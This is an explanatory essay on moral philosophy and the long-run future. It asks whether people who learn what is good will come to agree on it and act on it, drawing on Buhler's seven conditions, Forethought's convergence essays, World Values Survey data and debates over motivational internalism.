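# Moral belief and moral action: whether knowing what is good leads to a good future

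## From knowing what is good to bringing it about

People often hold moral beliefs that they do not act on. Someone may sincerely tell her friends that she ought to give part of her income to charity, yet give nothing all year. Philosophers since Plato have argued over whether such a person really holds the belief, whether it motivates her at all, or whether something else motivates her more. Whole societies can also fail to act on their moral beliefs. Hardly anyone doubts that it is bad for a child to die of an illness that a cheap treatment would have prevented. Yet millions of children die of easily preventable diseases every year, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how good the long-run future could be.

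Many people hope that a society that lasts long enough will learn what is good and then bring it about. The gap between moral belief and moral action matters for this hope, which treats several steps as one even though each can fail separately.

People can fail to bring about what is good because they do not know what is valuable, do not care enough about it, or are unable to achieve it. Charity provides an example of each failure. One person has never considered that strangers abroad might have a claim on her money. Another agrees that they do but buys a new kitchen instead. A third gives generously to a programme that helps nobody. More moral philosophy might change the first person's mind, but it would not help the second, who already agrees, and the third needs better evidence about charities.

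Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish much the same failures in discussing digital beings, computer-based minds that future people might create and might owe moral consideration. Future decision-makers could treat these beings badly because they hold the wrong moral view, because they hold the right one but do not care, or because they are wrong about the facts. A majority could also outvote the people who have both the right beliefs and the right motives. Factual mistakes are hard to classify because they can result from a failure to care. An owner who profits from digital labour, for example, has a motive to believe that the beings doing it are mere tools.

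Talk of finding out what is valuable seems to assume moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Antirealism denies this. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism* sets out an objection to antirealism that leads many philosophers to realism. If right and wrong depend on what people think, then genocide would be permissible in a world where most people approved of it, and surely it would not be. But an antirealist can still ask whether the future will go well. In *Better Futures*, the series to which *No Easy Eutopia* belongs, MacAskill (2025) proposes that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an antirealist can think of the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection (her idealised values). She may be ignorant of those values, indifferent to them, or powerless to act on them, so all three problems remain. However,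 she may have to accept a different answer for each person, whereas the realist expects one answer for everybody.

"Caring about the good" can also mean two things, and which one applies to a person affects whether new moral knowledge changes what they do. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series and by the same two authors, illustrates the difference with a woman named Alice. Alice may want to help the poor, fight racism or support a friend, and may believe that this is the best thing to do, but would carry on even if she learned that something else was better. Philosophers call this motivation to do good *de re*, "of the thing itself". Alternatively, she may want to do whatever is best. She then helps the poor because she thinks that is best, and would switch if she learned otherwise. This is motivation to do good *de dicto*, "of what is said", and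 it gives her a reason to investigate what is best.

Much everyday kindness presumably comes from wanting to help a friend for the friend's sake, and there is nothing inferior about that motive. But it does not change in response to discoveries about what matters most. If Alice cares only about poverty, proof that some other problem matters a thousand times more will not change her priorities. Forethought's essay describes most people today as having "a bunch of things they like, including their own power", and little interest in discovering the good as such. This is an impression unsupported by any survey, though it does not seem unfair.

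### The optimistic argument

The case for hope is that if humanity avoids extinction, people would have centuries, perhaps vastly longer, to think about ethics. They would also have better education and better tools, possibly including AI advisers that reason about ethics better than any human. On this view, with that much time and help they would probably work out what is good, and once they knew, they would do it. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, lists a realist version of this argument, as "discoverable moral reality", among the arguments for expecting human expansion into space to go well. He cites as evidence that otherwise different value systems agree on some things, such as the badness of suffering.

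Moral philosophy may be a young subject. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* observes that two thirds of the notable philosophical thought experiments on Wikipedia's list date from after 1900, which at least suggests that the methods are still improving. Factual discoveries sometimes change moral views too, as when the theory of evolution weakened the idea that humans and animals differ in kind. People could also reach a good future by aiming for it, even though good futures make up a tiny share of the possible ones. As Forethought's essay notes, very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them.

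More people seem to accept this argument than have defended it in writing. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a future with most of the value it could have. They thought that, under the right conditions, he would figure out what is valuable, come to want it, and mostly succeed in achieving it. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the series, draws the practical implication that a person who is nearly certain that the future will converge on the correct moral views should work on survival.

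### Buhler's seven conditions

Jim Buhler, who writes about the values that powerful civilisations are likely to have, thinks the optimists have overlooked how much must go right. According to Buhler (2023), in *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen*, agents will do what is objectively best only if all of the following hold:

1. A moral truth exists.
2. Agents can find it and recognise it for what it is.
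3. They do find something that they recognise as a moral truth.
4. They accept it without conditions, however counterintuitive it may be.
5. What they have found really is the moral truth.
6. They make no practical mistake in acting on it.
7. They stick to it for ever, with no drift in their values.

Conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5 are about finding out what is good, condition 4 is about caring about it, and condition 6 is about being able to bring it about. Condition 7 requires all of these to last.

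Buhler has some sympathy for the idea that pleasure and suffering are objectively good and bad, but doubts that there are moral truths independent of sentience. If the truth is more complicated than "pleasure is good and suffering is bad", he sees no reason to assume that anyone could identify it with enough confidence. People who do find it may dislike it. He quotes the writer Brian Tomasik, who said that if someone published the moral truth in a book he would read it "out of interest" and then go on doing what moved him emotionally. Motivational internalists and externalists disagree about whether Tomasik could really accept the book's contents and feel no motivation to act on them. Buhler's remaining reason concerns the limits on carrying out a moral aim, since competition may select against agents who hold the correct values.

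He assigns no probabilities to the seven conditions. If they are independent and each has probability *p*, the chance that all of them hold is *p*⁷. Even at 80% each, that is only about 21%, and at 50% each it is 0.8%. For a 50% chance of overall success, each condition would need a probability of roughly 91%.

These figures make the optimist's position look worse than it is. The correct formula multiplies the probability of condition 1 by the probability of condition 2 *given* condition 1, then by the probability of condition 3 given both, and so on. Using 80% for every condition assumes that meeting one doesn't change the probability of meeting the next. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* illustrates this mistake with the case of Sally Clark, whom police arrested for murder after two of her infant sons had died at about the same age. Whatever makes one such death likely in a family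 may make a second likely too, so squaring the probability of one death doesn't give the probability of two.

Differences in how good civilisations are at ethics can greatly raise the overall chance of passing every step, even if the average pass rate per step stays the same. Suppose half of all civilisations are good at ethics and pass each of seven steps with probability 95%, while the other half pass each with probability 65%. The average pass rate per step is 80%, but the overall chance of passing all seven is 37%, compared with 21% if every civilisation had an 80% chance at each step. If the two halves instead have pass rates of 90% and 10%, the average is 50% and the overall chance is 24%, compared with 0.8% if every civilisation had a 50% chance at each step.

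In a comment on Buhler's post, Wei Dai gave a reason to think the steps are correlated. Perhaps a civilisation cannot become truly powerful unless it can do philosophy and is generally motivated by the results. He attributed part of the West's dominance to its invention of logic and science. Buhler conceded that this might cover conditions 3 to 7, since the most capable civilisations would be the ones that overcame those obstacles. It cannot help with conditions 1 and 2, because skill cannot create a moral truth or make one discoverable. If those two are 80% likely each and competence guarantees the rest, the total is 64% rather than 21%.

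But Dai's suggestion needs a strong premise. Buhler replied that it would make the orthogonality thesis (the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal) nearly false. Another commenter objected that science gave the West better ships and firearms, and that genocide, colonisation and factory farming followed. This history does seem to support a link between reasoning and power much better than one between reasoning and good conduct. Success at one step could even make success at another less likely. The further inquiry takes people from their present opinions, the stranger their conclusions may seem to them, and the less they may want to act on them. That would put the true figure below the simple product.

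Buhler's list of conditions is also a problem, because any process looks unlikely if one divides it into enough stages and is reluctant to give any of them a probability above 90%. Some of the conditions are also not strictly necessary for a good outcome. People can do the right thing without recognising it as a moral truth, as a de re altruist does when what she happens to care about is what matters.

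Finally, the product measures the chance of complete success and counts everything else as failure. One commenter told Buhler that humans fail conditions 4 to 7, yet moral facts occasionally influence them in ways that matter. Buhler agreed, adding that the more fragile or complex the moral truth is, the further from it we should expect people's actions to be. Even if the probabilities of the seven steps stay the same, the expected value of the future depends heavily on how much value the futures that fall short achieve. If the 21% figure is correct and the other 79% of futures achieve on average 40% of the value they could have, the expected total is about 53% of what is possible. If they achieve 1%, it is about 22%.

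### WAM-convergence and the narrow target

Forethought's essay addresses a question closely related to Buhler's, but without requiring perfection. WAM-convergence (widespread, accurate and motivational convergence) means that most people with power reach an accurate understanding of what makes the future good and are significantly motivated to pursue the good de dicto. Any one of the three conditions can be missing. A society united behind a mistaken creed has widespread and motivating agreement without accuracy. If everyone sees what ought to happen but nobody cares much about it, motivation is missing, as in the charity case, but across a whole society. If only a minority has both the right view and the motive, what it achieves will depend on its dealings with everyone else.

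The definition covers finding out what is good and caring about it. The essay mostly assumes that people are able to bring it about, since it examines whether WAM-convergence would occur under "reasonably good conditions", in which no major obstacle, such as an early lock-in of values or institutions, prevents people from producing a very good future if they want one.

Such demanding agreement would be needed because of a premise that Moorhouse and MacAskill call "no easy eutopia". They put the value of futures on a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. They set the values in between by comparing futures with gambles, so a future scores below 0.5 if a coin-flip between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain. A mostly-great future scores above 0.5.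 The premise is that only a narrow range of futures scores this high, so humanity is unlikely to reach one unless people try more seriously than they do today to promote what is best.

"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free to live as they like, with no war, a restored natural world and hardly any animal suffering. It argues that even this future could fall far short of the best one achievable, though it acknowledges that this is not obvious. The inhabitants might be wrong about which beings count morally, how many people there should be, or what makes a life go well, and they might not notice.

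They argue that one flaw could destroy so much value because value may behave like a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If six factors, each scored between 0 and 1, have the values 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because of the single 0.03. In the general version of the model, each of *N* independent factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the expected product is 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors, that is about 0.03, while a one-in-a-thousand lucky future scores about 0.48. Only around 1.5% of futures score even half that.

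This toy model assumes that its factors are independent, as does the simple product of Buhler's conditions, but a society wise enough to get one factor right may well do better on the others. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never yield a future worse than nothing, although a civilisation that spread suffering animals across the galaxy would surely be that bad. Nobody knows how many factors there are, and the result depends heavily on the number. The model illustrates how a nearly ideal society could lose most of its value, but it gives no independent evidence that value works this way.

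Moorhouse and MacAskill examine the main theories of how value grows with resources more systematically, and they show how much the premise depends on the theory of value.

| Theory of value | Target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Narrow | Most reachable resources must go to almost exactly the best use; an ideal Milky Way is one galaxy in 20 billion |
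| The value of the whole universe has an upper limit | Narrow | Humanity's share is so small that value still grows roughly in proportion |
| Humanity's own contribution has a low upper limit, with goods and bads scored separately | Narrow | One star system's worth of bads among 10²² stars can be too much |
| Humanity's own contribution has a low upper limit, with bads subtracted from goods before scoring | Wide | A large surplus of good is enough, even alongside many bads |

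They regard the wide-target theory in the last row as implausible. It implies that a future with a million galaxies of horrors, exactly offset by goods elsewhere, is no better than extinction, and that adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future mostly-great. The theory in the first row also has a strange implication, that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. A reader who finds this harder to accept has some reason to doubt that the target is narrow. The fact that three of the four theories imply a narrow target doesn't settle much, because the theories need not be equally probable.

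Moral knowledge is much less of a worry if a wide range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. In an illustration with invented scores, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia 0.8 on theories that limit value and 0.0001 on a theory that does not. At 0.8, a society could fail several of Buhler's conditions and lose little. People who wanted freedom and comfort for themselves and their friends, without ever thinking about the good de dicto, might achieve most of that value through material abundance and ordinary decency. The serious dangers left would be ones like extinction and tyranny. At 0.0001, the same contented society has missed nearly everything, so it matters very much whether anyone is looking for what it missed. Even then, the 0.5 threshold for a mostly-great future has no special standing. Moving the future from 10% to 20% of its potential is worth as much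 on this scale as moving it from 45% to 55%, so people who cannot hope for a mostly-great future may still have a great deal to gain.

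## Whether people would come to share the correct moral view

If only a narrow range of futures is close to the best possible, people who want to reach one will have to agree on far more than whether torture is bad. MacAskill says in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a short summary of the essay on convergence, that even people with quite antirealist views have told him they expect such agreement.

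### Reasons to expect agreement

Much moral disagreement is disagreement about facts. Two people may quarrel over a law permitting euthanasia although both want to spare dying patients pain and protect them from greedy relatives. One expects the law to expose patients to pressure and the other does not, and evidence from countries with such laws could lead them to agree. Other disputes rest on errors in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. If factual disagreements and reasoning errors account for most moral disagreement, people will agree more as they learn more, without having to give up their deepest values.

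Moral philosophy may also have not yet produced agreement because it is young. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that belief in God held back the free development of moral reasoning, and that before the recent past very few atheists made ethics their life's work. He names Hume and Sidgwick as exceptions, and perhaps Buddha and Confucius. Most atheist philosophers after Sidgwick wrote about the meaning of moral language rather than about which acts are right, so Parfit dates the systematic study of non-religious ethics by many people to about 1960. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, which is more than 80,000 times as long as civilisation has lasted so far.

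Parfit thought that nobody could yet tell whether people would come to agree about ethics as they have about mathematics, and that high hopes were therefore not irrational. But more time will help only if ethics has a method that leads people to agree if they apply it for long enough. Mathematicians have proof, and it is not obvious that moral philosophers have anything comparable.

The slow progress may be due to the limits of the human brain. Forethought quotes a suggestion from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that our most celebrated philosophers are "like dogs walking on their hind legs", barely able to do philosophy at all. Forethought thinks it very likely that AI advisers will eventually reason about ethics better than any human can. With enough computing power, each person could also run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years and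 starting from different assumptions. She would then learn how far her conclusions depend on her starting assumptions, which no philosopher has been able to find out.

Excellent AI advice should remove most factual errors and slips in reasoning. Disagreements with other causes would remain, and nobody knows how common those are. People may also consult different AI advisers. If systems trained in very different ways all reached the same moral conclusion, that would be good evidence for it, much as independent laboratories can confirm a measurement. Agreement among systems that had all learned from the same books would be much weaker evidence.

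People might also come to agree through modesty. If they know that others are as careful and well informed as they are, they might treat one another's moral intuitions as evidence. A thousand such people who began with different opinions about how large the population should be could all move towards the average. This makes sense if the question has an answer and each intuition is a rough estimate of it. If it has no answer, a person's intuition is evidence only of what that person thinks, and others have no reason to move towards it.

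### What people agree on now

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Forethought doubts this agreement will last, because these things are useful for almost any aim. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, and preference theorists to the extent that people get what they want. Both favour curing malaria, because it makes people feel bad and stops them from doing what they want, but neither values health for its own sake.

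With better technology, people could pursue what they ultimately value much more directly. A hedonist might then move towards a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, and a preference theorist would see less and less value in it. Two groups could agree on the first thousand improvements to make and still disagree about the next one. If one group's choice at that point rules out the other's best future, their earlier agreement will not have helped much.

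Social pressure also produces agreement. Anyone who voices very unusual moral views risks disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate, and people often come to believe what they profess under pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons today disapprove of it. Their disapproval is presumably sincere, but it owes more to federal power than to the merits of monogamy. Pressure could equally well unite people behind a false view. A creed that forbids its followers to hold any other, and tells them to convert outsiders, has an advantage over tolerant creeds whether or not it is true. Past moral progress is similarly hard to use as evidence, since people with modern values naturally approve of the changes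 that produced those values.

### Whether values are converging

It is unclear whether moral opinion around the world is converging at all. Between 1981 and 2022 the World Values Survey questioned 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once. One can test for convergence by putting every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, taking each country's average, and measuring the spread (standard deviation) of those averages in each of the survey's seven waves. Of the 40 values questions asked in all seven waves, 27 showed a growing spread. From the first wave to the last, the spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in a child.

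In the survey's first round in each country, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as important. In the latest rounds, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. Values have diverged most between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, mainly over personal freedom and tolerance, while neighbouring countries have grown more alike.

The divergence also appears among 33 countries that supplied data in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s, which suggests that the spread did not grow only because more varied countries joined the survey in later waves. In that group, values were more spread out in both later decades than in the 1990s, with no significant difference between the later two. The overall trend is modest, at about 0.004 per wave on the 0-to-1 scale, and has slowed.

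Countries can move in the same direction and still end up further apart. Canada and Hong Kong both roughly doubled their income per person between 2000 and 2020, and people in both came to see homosexuality as more justifiable. But Canada's average rose from 0.49 to 0.74 and Hong Kong's from 0.29 to 0.44, so the gap between them grew by half. The newer *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* covers 150 unwritten rules of behaviour and draws on 25,422 people in 90 societies. The general loosening of norms it reports could occur whether societies were becoming more alike, less alike or neither.

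The survey figures are evidence against the idea that trade, travel and mass media alone will unite the world's values. They are much weaker evidence about what people would believe after long reflection, because they record current opinions, which people usually haven't examined at length. Some of the divergence may even come from disagreement about facts. Countries with similar religions tend to have similar values, even after allowing for wealth and geography, and better-informed people might come to agree on whether there is a God who forbids divorce.

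### Reflection as a long walk

Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres will still be close together, whichever way they go. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but 2.8 kilometres apart after 100 miles. On this view, people agree today partly because hardly anyone has reflected very far. Technology could increase disagreement, since some people may stay human while others alter their own minds in many different ways.

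Whether people's moral views drift apart as they reflect depends on whether anything draws those views together. Suppose that moral views lie along a line and that each round of reflection moves a person one unit left or right at random. After 10,000 rounds, she will typically be about 100 units from where she started. Now suppose that each round also moves everyone 1% of the way towards the same fixed point. After enough rounds, people will typically be about seven units from that point, wherever they began.

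So even a weak pull would keep the paths from spreading without limit, and the picture of diverging walkers assumes there is none. But a weak pull might not be enough. If only views within one unit of the fixed point lead to a nearly ideal future, about one walker in nine would hold such a view at any given time.

### If there is no moral truth

Antirealists have to explain what would pull people toward the correct moral view. The simplest antirealist position is a form of subjectivism on which, for me, one outcome is better than another if and only if I prefer it. "Accurate" convergence would then mean that everyone else comes to share my present preferences. That is very unlikely, especially since some of my preferences are about me. My desire not to starve is much stronger than my desire that people in general not starve, and everyone else has a similar preference about themselves.

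A more sophisticated subjectivist appeals to idealised values instead, which allows for mistakes. A man who gives his savings to a fraudulent charity would not have wanted to do so had he known the facts. This view also revives the hope of agreement, because people whose present values conflict might share the same idealised values.

People's idealised views would coincide if there were one objectively correct way to idealise a person and it led everyone to the same conclusions. But people usually become subjectivists because they doubt that objective standards of value exist, and an objectively correct way of reflecting looks like another such standard. If each person instead reflects in the way she prefers, Forethought sees two obstacles to agreement. Ethics has many "free parameters", or details that a moral theory leaves open, and so does the process of reflection.

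Suppose that two people, Rosa and Karim, agree on far more than two moral philosophers usually do. Both have become classical utilitarians, so they think the best future is the one with the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. They also agree on every fact, and both believe that a suitable computer could be happy.

Rosa and Karim now have a galaxy to fill and must decide which experiences are best. Rosa ranks calm, wordless contentment highest, while Karim prefers the thrill of finally understanding something difficult. Each can know exactly what goes on in a mind having either experience. If antirealism is true, there is no further fact about how much the experiences are worth, so neither has overlooked anything. Other candidates include experiences that no human has had, and some that a human could not have without ceasing to be the same person.

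They must also decide what to build. Contentment might need only a small, simple circuit, which Rosa would copy in enormous numbers, while understanding might need large minds with memories and language. Their disagreement about experience is now also about how to use nearly every atom in the galaxy.

How much Rosa and Karim lose from this disagreement depends on how much each values the other's choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that Rosa values her own design at 100 units of happiness per unit of energy and Karim's at 1, while Karim values them the other way round. If Karim decides everything, Rosa gets 1% of the value she thought possible. If ten equally powerful groups each favour a different design, value the others at 1% of their own, and divide the galaxy equally, each gets about 11%. But if Rosa valued Karim's design at 80 units, she would lose only a fifth of the value by letting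 him decide everything. Free parameters make some disagreement likely, but to show that it would lead to a large loss, one also needs the premise that the target is narrow, meaning that each group sees little value in designs other than its own.

Forethought argues that shared human preferences are very unlikely to lead Rosa and Karim to the same answer, even though they have similar brains and a common evolutionary history, because the number of possible answers is astronomical. This seems right for very exotic experiences, about which we had no occasion to evolve preferences. It is less convincing for broad questions, such as whether agony is worse than boredom.

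Utilitarians have a comparatively easy task, because other people must also decide what makes a life go well, whether anything matters besides welfare (the survival of wild nature, for instance), and how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. If the hundredth great symphony adds less value than the first, they need to know how much less.

### Choosing how to reflect

Perhaps Rosa and Karim disagree only because they have not reflected in the right way. Identifying Rosa's idealised values requires specifying how to idealise her, and there seem to be three main options.

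One is to give her all the facts. But a mind able to hold all the facts would be vastly larger than Rosa's and might want things she cannot understand, so it isn't clear why its wishes should count as hers. The outcome could also depend on the order in which she learned the facts. She might become a different person depending on whether she hears the case for animal rights before or after she takes a job on a farm. Facts also don't settle how she should resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. Most antirealists believe she cannot derive what to want from incomplete knowledge of the world, and if they are right, completing that knowledge would not help.

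Another option is to rely on the standards of reflection that Rosa already accepts. But those standards may conflict, since she may want her views to be consistent and also want to keep several convictions that clash. Treating her present standards as final also means she can't be wrong about them, yet people do criticise their own ways of thinking, sometimes because they dislike where those have led.

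The remaining option is to use the standards Rosa would accept after reflecting well. That is circular, since we wanted to know what counts as reflecting well. Requiring only that she approve of the procedure afterward is too weak a test, because she would probably also approve of one that turned her into a fanatic.

Philosophers have a standard method for working out their views, called reflective equilibrium, in which they adjust their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* treats the choice of starting judgements as an open question, and a permissive answer includes all of them. Philosophers must also choose how much weight to give a simple principle when it conflicts with a persistent intuition.

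Researchers have used computer models to test whether the method of reflective equilibrium increases agreement. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every individual was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The community still seldom settled on a small number of end points, even with many constraints on how the individuals deliberated. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, also found no unique result in his simulations, but the method did increase agreement. These results are compatible, and they fit the expectation that reflection brings people closer without bringing them to one view. Simulations are a poor guide to how much closer, because real people meet arguments that nobody has yet thought of.

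An antirealist can accept much of this looseness, because different ways of idealising a person's values may agree on which futures are terrible even if they disagree on which is best. Almost any sensible way of idealising Rosa would have her reject a galaxy full of torment, so she can call creating one a mistake without first finding the single correct procedure. That sort of agreement might be enough to avoid the worst futures, but it would be enough to reach a mostly-great future only if a wide range of futures counted as mostly great.

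### What a moral truth would add

If moral realism is true, there is a correct moral view for people to agree on, but it can bring them to agreement only if they have some way to detect it. Forethought mentions two possibilities. The arguments for the correct view might be so much stronger than those for its rivals that careful thinkers would come to accept it from any starting point. Or the value of an experience might be apparent to whoever has it.

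If either is right, aliens and AI systems that reflected under good conditions would tend to reach the same conclusions as we would. Forethought therefore thinks that broad agreement among all kinds of minds and almost no agreement among any of them are each more likely than the popular middle position, that humans will agree with one another but not with aliens. This reasoning again depends on the target being narrow. Shared human nature may well lead humans to agree on a rough description of a good future, which might be enough on a wide-target theory.

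The idea that experience reveals its own value fits a kind of hedonism on which goodness is a property of conscious experiences. On this view, we have direct access to that property, and contact with it makes us more likely to believe that the experience is good. Pain is the most persuasive case for a view like this, because a person in agony does not seem to infer from a theory that her state is bad. If the view is correct, Rosa and Karim could settle their disagreement by each trying the other's favourite experience.

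People might be unable to reach the correct moral view. The best experiences may need a mind so unlike a human one that a person could not have them and still be the same person, just as a bat could not find out what being human is like while remaining a bat. It is also hard to tell insight from conditioning. A drug that acts powerfully on the brain's reward system can convince a user that nothing else in life compares with it. He may have discovered something, or the drug may have produced a conviction he would have had whatever the experience was worth. Even a reliable sense of how good an experience is would not settle how many people there should be, or whether it matters that some have much more than others.

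Moral truth may cover only part of ethics. Parfit argued that some moral questions could have true answers on which people would eventually agree, while others had none. To support the view that there are true claims about reasons, he described someone who will die under a falling rock unless he moves, and who wants above all to survive. People in every civilisation would accept that he has a reason to move. An antirealist can accept this too, because the example includes the man's wish to live. Parfit considered it an open question whether any reasons of this undeniable kind are moral ones.

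If he was right about partial objectivity, much depends on which moral questions have answers. People might agree completely, and with good reason, that suffering is bad and that everyone's happiness counts equally, and still have no truth to appeal to when they choose between Rosa's galaxy and Karim's. Where there is a truth, people may not like it. Forethought expects that, if realism holds, the correct view would strike most people as very weird. That makes it easier to imagine them all believing it than all wanting to act on it.

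## Whether a moral belief is enough to motivate

In Plato's *Republic*, as the philosopher J. L. Mackie read it, rulers who come to know the Good will pursue it whatever else they want, so a city can safely give them unchecked power. People who expect a well-advised dictator to learn what is good and do it seem to assume something similar. But contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that moral knowledge overrides every other motive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006). They still disagree about whether a moral judgement has to motivate at all.

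People usually feel some inclination to do what they judge right, and the inclination changes when their judgement does. A woman who thinks she ought to keep a promise, even though a stranger needs her help, feels some inclination to keep it. If she decides that the stranger matters more, she becomes inclined to help the stranger instead. Most other beliefs don't work like this. Believing that an antibiotic cures a certain infection doesn't motivate someone to take it unless they also think they have the infection and want to get rid of it. Yet plenty of people agree that they ought to give to charity and then give nothing, so moral judgement and motivation can't be very closely connected.

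### Three claims that seem to conflict

Michael Smith made this puzzle famous in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates it as three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent:

1. Moral judgements express beliefs about an objective matter of fact, namely what it is right to do.
2. If someone judges that it is right to do something, then, other things being equal, she has some motivation to do it.
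3. Motivation requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and desires and beliefs are separate states.

If claims 1 and 3 are true, it should be possible to believe that giving is right without having any desire to give. Claim 2 seems to rule this out.

Claim 3 is the Humean theory of motivation. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume argued that morality influences what people do, since otherwise nobody would bother to teach it, but that reason alone never does. Through reason I can learn that something I would like exists, or how to get it. I may wrongly think that a distant fruit is tasty, or choose the wrong way to reach it, but Hume saw no other mistake I could make about the fruit. He concluded that moral distinctions do not come from reason. Elsewhere he wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching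 of one's finger.

Modern Humeans argue that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. If I believe there is milk in the fridge and find none, I should give up the belief. If I want there to be milk in the fridge and find none, I have no reason to give up the desire, and may go to the shop. If a single state were both a belief and a desire, then apparently I should give it up when it didn't match the facts, yet would have no reason to. Margaret Little has replied that one state could be both if the belief and the desire were about different things. A virtuous person's state of mind could be a belief *that suffering ought to be relieved* and also a desire *that it be relieved*. This removes the contradiction, but it does not show that anyone has such states.

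The main positions differ over which claim to give up.

| Position | Claim given up | What happens when someone judges that giving is right |
|---|---|---|
| Noncognitivism (A. J. Ayer) | 1 | She expresses an attitude in favour of giving, so she already has some motivation |
| Externalism (Philippa Foot) | 2 | She forms a belief, which motivates her only if she also has a suitable desire |
| Anti-Humeanism (John McDowell) | 3 | Her belief moves her by itself, or produces the desire that does |
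| Smith's rationalism | None | She forms a belief about what she would want if fully rational, and is irrational if she has no matching desire |

Externalism is the least comforting of these views for anyone who hopes that people will learn what is good and then do it. If Ayer was right, people who agree in their moral judgements already agree to some extent in what they want, but there is no moral fact for them to have discovered. McDowell thought that someone who sees a situation as a virtuous person sees it will feel moved to act. On his view, anyone who remains unmoved has failed to understand something, and better understanding would help. But this sets a much higher standard for moral knowledge, so a society could accept every true moral sentence and still not know what is good in McDowell's sense.

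Smith keeps all three claims by analysing what a moral belief is about. On his view, to believe that an act is right is roughly to believe that we would all want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. Such a belief is separate from any desire, as Hume held, but a person who has the belief without the desire fails by her own standards. The analysis also requires that fully rational people would want the same things. According to Star's *Smith, Michael*, Smith once thought it fairly easy to see that they would, but came to treat this as an open question. If they would not, his view implies that there are no moral facts.

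### How much internalists claim

Philosophers who accept claim 2 are motivational internalists, but they mean quite different things by it:

- **Strong internalism:** a moral judgement motivates by itself, without the help of any separate desire.
- **Weak internalism:** necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it, which her other desires may outweigh.
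- **Conditional internalism:** necessarily, anyone who makes such a judgement either has some motivation to act on it or is practically irrational. Other versions replace rationality with being psychologically normal or morally perceptive.
- **Deferred internalism:** necessarily, if someone makes such a judgement, then either she has some motivation to act on it, or some suitably related moral judgements come with motivation. These may be her own past judgements or, in one version, those of her community.

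None of these implies that people will do what they think right. Even in the early version of the triad in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), by Smith, Lewis and Johnston, the motive is "not necessarily overriding". Externalists deny any necessary connection between moral judgement and motivation. They think moral judgements motivate most people because of what those people happen to want.

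The conditional version may be too weak to create the original puzzle. David Brink objected that if an irrational person can believe an act is right without wanting to do it, then belief and desire are separable, as Humeans say, and nobody needs to give up any of the claims that created the puzzle. Smith disagreed, but Brink's objection does suggest that conditional internalists and externalists are closer than they sound, since both accept that a person can judge an act right and feel no motivation to do it.

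### Smith's argument from changes of mind

Smith's main argument for internalism begins with how reliably motivation follows a change of moral view. Suppose Jones thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. Thomson then persuades her that it is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop protesting, at least if she is a good and strong-willed person. The internalists' simple explanation is that a new moral judgement brings a new motive.

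Externalists need some desire that stays the same throughout and makes Jones's other motives change. Smith argued that this could only be the desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, which is called motivation to do good de dicto. He objected that this account gives an unattractive picture of good people. If Jones comes to believe that she ought to visit a sick neighbour, we would hope that she wants to comfort the neighbour. On the view Smith attributed to externalists, she visits because she wants to do the right thing. Smith thought that good people care directly about their friends, justice and other people's welfare, and he called caring only about doing what one believes right "a fetish or moral vice".

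The objection would be a good one against someone whose only moral motive was a desire to do what is right. But David Copp and Sigrún Svavarsdóttir both replied that externalists don't have to describe good people that way. Someone can want to do what is right and also love her children. Copp added that a good person might be disposed to start wanting whatever she comes to think is right, without deriving the new desire from a more general one.

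Svavarsdóttir defended a view closer to the one Smith attacked. She thought that good people have a desire to be moral, which helps move them from judging that they ought to visit the neighbour to wanting to visit. They need not think about morality on the way to the hospital. The desire to visit can also become independent of the desire to be moral, as when someone who started visiting out of duty grows fond of the person she visits.

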